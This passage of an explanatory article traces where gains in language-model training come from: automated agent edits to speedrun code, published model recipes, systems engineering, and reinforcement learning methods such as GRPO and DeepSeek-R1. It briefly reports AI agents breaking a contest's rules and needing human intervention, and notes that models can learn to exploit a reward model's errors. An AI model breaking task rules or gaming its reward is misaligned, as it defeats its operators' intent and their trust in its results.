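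An AI system from the company Recursive did better in June 2026, cutting the record by 3%, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. Wang's short report doesn't give the cost or the amount of human help, which can be considerable. When the company Prime Intellect ran two agents on another version of the contest, its staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the agents, but sometimes because the agents had broken the rules or become stuck on one method.

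The clearest test of whether automated edits carry over to a larger model comes from Karpathy's nanochat, a program of about 3,000 lines that trains a small chatbot from scratch. His tool, autoresearch, has an agent edit the program, train a model for a few minutes, and keep the edit if the loss falls. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tried about 700 edits on a 12-block model in two days and kept about 20. Together, those edits cut the time a 24-block model took to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

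The result is a speed-up of 1.12×, so the 20 edits that the agent kept were worth about 0.6% each on average. The test at the larger size confirmed only their combined gain, so some may have contributed nothing. Some corrected oversights, such as a missing scaling factor in the attention layer and a set of parameters without regularization (The Bitcoin Street Journal, *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch*, 2026). The software company Apidog reports that a second round lowered the time to 1.65 hours, bringing the total speed-up from automated search to 1.22×.

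Not everything tuned on the small nanochat model transferred to larger ones. According to the documentation that Mintlify reproduces, the batch size of half a million tokens was chosen on a model with 12 blocks, and raising it to a million cut the training time of a 26-block model by about 5%. Karpathy now sets the batch size automatically from the model's depth. He accepts changes to nanochat only if they work across model sizes, which is a stricter rule than the speedrun's single target.

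### From $43,000 to $73

Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figures comparing nanochat with the original GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 Google TPU chips for a week, for about $43,000. In January 2026 nanochat reached a slightly higher score on CORE, the average of 22 tasks that the DataComp-LM team used, in 3.04 hours for about $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 600, or about 2.5 per year. At the same hourly price, the later 1.65-hour run would cost about $40, less than a thousandth of what GPT-2 cost.

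In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests how the factor of 600 might divide:

| Source | Factor | Share in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Better text | 8 | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Systems work | 2.5 | 14% |

Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend, in which arithmetic per dollar improved by about 30% a year. Byrnes says the rest is a plausible split that he didn't check in detail.

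Gundlach's figures are a partial check on Byrnes's. He compares list prices and peak speeds for the 2019 and 2024 chips and gets about 11× for hardware. He estimates about 2.25× for systems work from Karpathy's 2024 replication of the largest GPT-2, which cost $672. That is close to Byrnes's 2.5×, but Gundlach warns that errors in his inputs could mean there was no gain at all. With both of his values, a factor of about 24 remains for algorithms and text together, compared with Byrnes's 40.

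Gundlach also questions how much of the data gain comes from better text. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on about 100 billion tokens, making roughly ten passes through a small collection. Karpathy matched its HellaSwag score with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, almost none of them repeated. Gundlach guesses that better text of the same quantity would account for a gain of only 2× to 4×, and that the rest would come from more varied text and a better training length. The training length is a single number in the program, but OpenAI would also have needed a larger collection to avoid the repetition. The boundary between a short edit and better data is therefore unclear here, as it was with the Chinchilla correction.

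### What large models kept

Contest edits cost little to try and to undo. A developer of a large model has to commit to one recipe for weeks, so the choices in published models show which changes developers trust. These are the choices in GPT-3 and in six model families from 2024 and 2025, according to their developers' reports:

| Model | Normalization | Positions | Feed-forward layer | Optimizer | Mixture of experts |
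|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Pre-norm, layer normalization | Learned | GELU | Adam | No |
| Llama 3 | Pre-norm, RMSNorm | Rotary | SwiGLU | AdamW | No |
| OLMo 2 | RMSNorm on each layer's output, query-key normalization | Rotary | SwiGLU | AdamW | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Pre-norm, RMSNorm | Rotary, on part of each head | SwiGLU | AdamW | Yes |
| Qwen3 | Pre-norm, RMSNorm, query-key normalization | Rotary | SwiGLU | Not stated | In two of eight models |
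| Kimi K2 | Pre-norm, RMSNorm | Rotary | SwiGLU | MuonClip | Yes |
| gpt-oss | Pre-norm, RMSNorm | Rotary, stretched with YaRN | SwiGLU, modified | Not stated | Yes |

All six newer families use RMSNorm, rotary positions and SwiGLU, so these three edits have survived. Gundlach and colleagues reverted them together with a fourth edit, pre-norm, for a joint loss of only 1.33×. Pre-norm doesn't distinguish GPT-3 from its successors, because OpenAI had already adopted it for GPT-2.

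Unlike the other models, Ai2's OLMo 2 normalizes each layer's output rather than its input, so that x' = x + Norm(F(x)). This keeps the direct path for gradients that pre-norm provides, but limits how much each layer adds.

Developers adopt the same changes partly because they read one another's reports and because software for training and running models supports the common design best. A developer who inherits a working recipe has little reason to risk a large run on testing whether GELU would have done almost as well. Widespread use therefore shows that a change is safe and probably helpful, but not how much compute it saves.

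The speedrun and the large models share only some changes. Contestants also adopted rotary positions, query-key normalization and a form of RMSNorm, but they use squared ReLU where nearly all the large models in the table use SwiGLU. The speedrun's extra skip connections and value embeddings, which add a learned vector for each token inside the attention layers, haven't become standard in large models. Muon is the main invention to spread from the speedrun to large models. METR notes that it went on to be used in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, another large Chinese model.

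### What developers credit

Meta built Llama 3 on a standard Transformer with a few small changes. In its 2024 paper on the model, Meta attributes the improvement over earlier Llama models mainly to better and more varied data and to more training compute. The largest version of Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 and 120 times that of GPT-3. Meta decided against a mixture of experts to keep training stable and simple.

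This is a developer's judgment rather than an experimental result. Meta also deliberately kept the old design, so its gains could hardly have come from a new one.

Other teams emphasize different sources of progress. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as its predecessor, and used earlier Qwen models to write some of them. DeepSeek attributes V3's low cost to designing its algorithms, software and use of hardware together. Ai2 attributes OLMo 2's steadier training to several short edits, and much of its improvement on benchmarks to a selected mix of high-quality text in the last part of training. In these reports, no developer claims that RMSNorm, rotary positions or SwiGLU was the main reason its model improved. But the developers' earlier models already used those edits, so they could not appear as new gains.

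### Stability as a benefit

Several published recipes fit Patel and Han's view that model changes helped mainly by preventing failures in large runs. For OLMo 2, Ai2 moved the normalization step, normalized queries and keys, changed the range of starting values, reduced ε in AdamW, removed weight decay from the token vectors, and filtered out documents with long repeated sequences. Each change takes at most a few lines of code, and Ai2 made them largely because its previous model had loss spikes and growing gradients. Moonshot added QK-Clip to Muon for a similar purpose.

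Edits that prevent loss spikes save less compute when a run can recover from the spikes. When Google trained PaLM, the loss spiked about 20 times. Each time, the team went back to a copy of the model saved roughly 100 steps before the spike and skipped a few hundred batches of text. If they lost 500 steps to each spike, they lost 10,000 in total, or about 4% of the run's 255,000 steps. An edit that prevented every spike would then have had a compute-equivalent gain of only about 1.04.

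Worse failures waste more compute, but preventing them may still save only a modest amount on average. Suppose a run has a one-in-five chance of failing beyond repair at the halfway point, and the developer restarts with the same odds after each failure. The expected number of failures per finished run is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each wastes half a run, so the expected compute is 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.125 times that of a run that can't fail.

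A stabilizing edit has a large benefit when the alternative is a smaller model or a much lower learning rate throughout training. HybridNorm's failure at three billion parameters and BERT's higher learning rate under pre-norm are examples at small sizes. For the largest models, public evidence is thin because nobody trains a second copy without the edit for comparison. Kimi K2's smooth run is consistent with QK-Clip being necessary, but DeepSeek also reported a run without unrecoverable spikes, using AdamW without QK-Clip.

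### Work outside the short edit

The speedrun fits on a single machine, so it leaves out most of the engineering in a large run. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 on up to 16,000 H100 processors, so it had to divide the model, the text and each passage among them. During one 54-day period, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Meta still kept training going more than 90% of the time by automating restarts, which no change to the model's equations could have replaced.

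Llama 3's training ran at 38% to 43% of its processors' theoretical speed. Going from 38% to 43% shortens a run by about 12%, slightly more than the 20 edits from autoresearch's first round did for nanochat. For V3, DeepSeek rewrote much of its software so that processors would spend less time waiting for one another, and did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the hardware handles faster than 16-bit ones. In smaller tests, the 8-bit arithmetic changed the loss by less than 0.25%.

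Byrnes points out that systems work, unlike better learning algorithms, has a ceiling. At 40% utilization, perfect software could speed up training by at most 2.5×, and a number can't be stored in less than one bit. The work continues, however, because each new chip and each larger cluster creates new bottlenecks.

Most figures also exclude the research needed to find the changes. DeepSeek estimated that V3's final training cost about $5.6 million and said this excluded earlier research and tests of architectures, algorithms and data. Yet Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations suggests that a lot of useful research needs little compute. He found that developers could have produced about half of them with no more than eight H100s, the same hardware as the speedrun, or with no more compute than GPT-2's training used. But his totals omit failed ideas, which took up most of the speedrun contestants'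 time.

### Recipes that companies don't publish

The table of large models covers only developers who describe their work. OpenAI withheld the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, data and training method from its 2023 report on GPT-4, and the companies with the most capable models have mostly done the same since. Outsiders therefore can't check Amodei's account of a steady supply of compute multipliers, or tell whether those multipliers come from short code changes, data or systems work.

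Companies that release open models also usually withhold some details of how they trained them. The report on gpt-oss describes the finished network but not the optimizer or the training text, and Alibaba and DeepSeek haven't released their training data. Ai2 is unusual in publishing its training text, code and intermediate results.

Gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025, still gives a hint about one closed laboratory. Its design is close to those of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, with the same three edits and a mixture of experts. Its less common features are also short code changes, such as a learned number in each attention head that lets the head ignore every token. If OpenAI had a much better basic design, it didn't use that design in gpt-oss. But a company has good reason to leave its most valuable methods out of a model it gives away, so gpt-oss is weak evidence of what OpenAI's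 best models contain.

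## Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Nearly all the measurements so far concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for correct answers. Epoch AI notes that existing estimates of algorithmic progress don't fully capture this stage, and that developers publish too little about how much compute it uses for anyone to work out a trend. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the group's index of the best models' abilities rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. This acceleration roughly coincides with the expansion of reinforcement learning, though timing alone can't establish the cause.

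### Learning from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, one round works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, including its reasoning. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
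3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average.
4. The optimizer makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a simple version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For a group of answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

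Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

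PPO, an older method, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

Both methods also limit how far one batch of answers can move the model. For each token, the program computes ρ, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. It then maximizes the average of

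min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where clip holds ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a token in a correct answer gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%. GRPO adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. Without that penalty, and for answers of equal length, the core takes three lines of PyTorch:

```
adv = (r - r.mean()) / (r.std(correction=0) + 1e-6)
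ratio = exp(logp - logp_old)
loss = -minimum(ratio * adv[:, None], ratio.clamp(0.8, 1.2) * adv[:, None]).mean()
```

Here `logp` holds the logarithm of each token's probability, with one row per answer.

DeepSeek first used GRPO on a seven-billion-parameter model that it had already fine-tuned on worked solutions. The model generated 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions, and a separate trained model scored them. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on grade-school problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems.

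### DeepSeek-R1

A much larger gain followed in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, without first being fine-tuned on worked solutions. Training used fixed rules to check the model's answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems, and to check that it had marked off its reasoning in the required format. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 answers to each.

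Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer as it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although the reward didn't directly require this. At step 8,200, DeepSeek changed a single number, doubling the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

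R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of example conversations, more fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, barely more than R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well responses suit users, R1 scored 87.6% and R1-Zero scored 24.7%. The simple reward for correct answers produced almost all the gain in mathematics, while the extra data and rewards mainly made the model more useful in conversation.

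### What the gain is worth in compute

Reinforcement learning after pretraining doesn't aim to lower the loss on ordinary text, so a compute-equivalent gain based on loss would miss its value. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg used benchmark scores instead. They fitted a curve of score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate how much compute would match the score of a reasoning model, which is trained to work through problems before answering. They then divided that estimate by the compute of the ordinary model that the reasoning model probably came from.

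On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. Across three benchmarks and models from OpenAI and Anthropic, estimates ranged from about 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

Ho and Berg think this gain is plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, at least on these benchmarks. It is slightly larger than the 7.2-fold gain in the statistical study that Ho co-wrote, but far smaller than the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated for the switch from the LSTM.

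The choice of model pairs is partly guesswork. For Anthropic, Ho and Berg had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Any other improvement between the two would inflate the estimate. Better pretraining methods in successive GPT models could lower it, because they make the fitted curve too steep and so understate the compute needed to match a reasoning model.

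Much of the gain also comes from longer output. Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and attributed about half the gain to training and half to thinking time. These halves are on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold gain would split into two factors of about 3.2. Extended thinking made the model's output 10 to 20 times as long.

Under the Chinchilla rule, a model pretrained with ten times the compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so each token takes about 3.2 times as much arithmetic. With heavy use, this larger model could need less compute overall than a smaller reasoning model that writes ten times as many tokens. However, the developer would have to find enough text to train the larger model, and the tenfold increase in compute covers only training.

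The gain varies by task too. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. The gains were largest in subjects such as mathematics, where a program can easily check the answer, and small in creative writing.

### Which edits raise the ceiling?

In reinforcement learning, a success rate often levels off, and a method with a lower ceiling may never catch up however much compute it gets. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore measured the ceiling and the speed of learning separately. They fitted the success rate R on held-out problems to

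R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the starting rate, C is the training compute and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The team, working mostly at Meta, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, mainly on a model with eight billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. It first tested edits one at a time on a method similar to GRPO:

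| Edit | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise (32-bit) numbers in the final layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different objective, CISPO or GSPO | Much higher ceiling |
| Leaving out problems whose answers all got the same reward | Higher ceiling |
| Retiring problems the model solved at least 90% of the time | Higher ceiling |
| PipelineRL, which updates the model while it is still writing answers | Similar ceiling, reached much sooner |
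| Dividing advantages by the spread in the group, by the spread in the batch, or not at all | Little difference |

The precision edit helps because one program writes the answers and another trains the model, and they round numbers differently. If the first gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the second gives it 0.55, their ratio ρ is 1.1 before the model has been updated. Using 32-bit numbers for the model's final layer in both programs reduces the mismatch.

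CISPO is also a short edit. GRPO ignores a token in a correct answer once ρ passes the upper limit, while CISPO caps the token's weight and keeps learning from it:

```
loss = -(ratio.clamp(max=5).detach() * adv[:, None] * logp).mean()
```

Caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave similar results. With the older objective, changing the upper limit changed the ceiling itself.

These first ceilings are uncertain because the team had to extrapolate them from a short stretch of training. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 processor-hours, and the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500.

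Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reverted each choice in turn, in runs of 16,000 processor-hours. Every version had a ceiling within about 0.02 of the others, the margin of error the team estimated from three repeated runs. Reverting the precision edit made little difference, even though that edit had raised the ceiling by 0.09 on its own. The edits probably overlap, as pre-norm and warm-up do, because several of them make training more stable.

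Reverting an edit mostly slowed learning. With the older objective in place of CISPO, the steepness of the learning curve, B, fell from 2.01 to 1.77. If C_mid, the compute needed for half the eventual gain, stayed the same, the model would need about 16% more compute to make 90% of that gain. The precision edit still helped in a larger mixture-of-experts model, so Khatri and colleagues recommend keeping edits that look redundant in a small model. They are inconsistent about PipelineRL, crediting it mainly with speed in the main text but with a higher performance ceiling in an appendix.

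Other changes raised the ceiling of the full recipe but delayed the gains:

| Version of ScaleRL | Ceiling | Processor-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Batches of 2,048 answers instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger pretrained model, the mixture of experts Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

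The changes in the second and third rows each alter little more than one number, and anyone running only a short test would have rejected both. On the fitted curves, the standard version has made half its total gain after 2,542 hours, while the version with longer answers has made only about 6% of its total gain by then.

Changing the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32, with the total batch size fixed, made little difference. Khatri and colleagues left larger batches for later work. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) further studies how to use compute for sampling answers.

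### Edits that help only some models

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, ran a shared re-test at Alibaba, much like those of pretraining changes at Google and Tencent. They used Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters, in both base versions and aligned versions that Alibaba had already trained further. They trained them on easy, medium or hard sets of 5,000 mathematics problems each and tested them on six benchmarks. Whether an edit helped often depended on the model or the problems:

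| Edit | Where it helped | Where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Not dividing advantages by the standard deviation | Easy problems | Hard problems |
| Raising the upper limit on ρ from 1.2 to 1.28 | Aligned models | Base models, which sometimes got worse |
| Giving every token equal weight instead of every answer | Base models | Aligned models, which mostly did worse |
| Ignoring answers that hit the length limit | Limit of 8,000 tokens | Limit of 20,000 tokens, where the benefit was much smaller |

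The first result follows from the formula for advantages. If seven of eight answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65. If four are right and four wrong, every advantage is 1 or −1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. This can destabilize training on easy problems. It made little difference on hard ones, which fits the finding by Khatri's team that the choice hardly matters.

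The Alibaba team then combined two edits, weighting every token equally and computing the standard deviation over the whole batch. On the base models, the combination beat both GRPO and DAPO, which adds several techniques to GRPO. The evidence is limited because the team presented most results as curves, listed only one random seed and tested only one family of models. The aligned models gained only about two percentage points from further training.

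### What the short objective needs

A model trained with GRPO can learn only from problems it sometimes solves. If it solves a problem one time in ten, a group of 16 answers has about an 81% chance of including a correct one. If it solves the problem one time in a thousand, the chance is 1.6%. A much weaker model would therefore have learned very little about competition mathematics from the same three lines of code.

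DeepSeek's reinforcement learning started from a strong pretrained model. The model's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models. A strong starting model also helped in the ScaleRL tests, where the larger model passed the eight-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

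The method also needs many problems whose answers a program can check. R1-Zero went through its training problems 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 problems given the number of steps. DeepSeek made less progress in software engineering, where slow tests held up training. When a trained model gives the rewards, the model in training can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second round. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments for reinforcement learning. As in pretraining, much of the gain from a short piece of code depends on the training data.

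The last requirement is compute. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training. In the ScaleRL experiments, 64 of every 80 processors only generated answers, while 16 updated the model. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 processor-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. At that share, a 27-fold increase would use as much compute as pretraining. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated that if reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it could reach the limit of total training compute within about a year, and its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year. The early gains took little additional compute partly because reinforcement learning had started from such a small share of training compute.

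### New abilities or old ones?

If reinforcement learning mainly draws out what a model has already learned, much of the credit for its gains belongs to pretraining. *DeepSeekMath* offers evidence for this view. Reinforcement learning raised Maj@K, the share of problems for which the most common of K answers is right, but not Pass@K, the share for which at least one is right. The trained model gave correct answers more consistently, but didn't solve problems that the earlier model couldn't solve in K attempts.

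*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) cites an experiment by Gandhi and colleagues in which reinforcement learning improved Qwen a lot but Llama only a little. One proposed explanation is that Qwen already showed useful behaviors, such as checking its work, which the training could then strengthen.

But DeepSeek's early experiment used only questions from the earlier fine-tuning and a simple method of sampling answers, which the company suggested might be why Pass@K didn't rise. Longer training may do more. According to Khatri and colleagues, a project called ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 processor-hours and found solution strategies beyond those of the original model. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who argue that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by combining old ones.

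Pass@K can also hide a useful gain. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will almost certainly get it right at least once in 64 attempts, so raising its success rate to 80% barely changes Pass@64. But a user who asks once would get a correct answer eight times as often. Small improvements in reliability matter more on longer tasks because they compound with each step. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time, it finishes without error in about 35% of attempts. At 99% per step, it does so in about 90%. Training that only made existing skills more reliable could therefore let a model complete tasks that it had almost always failed before.
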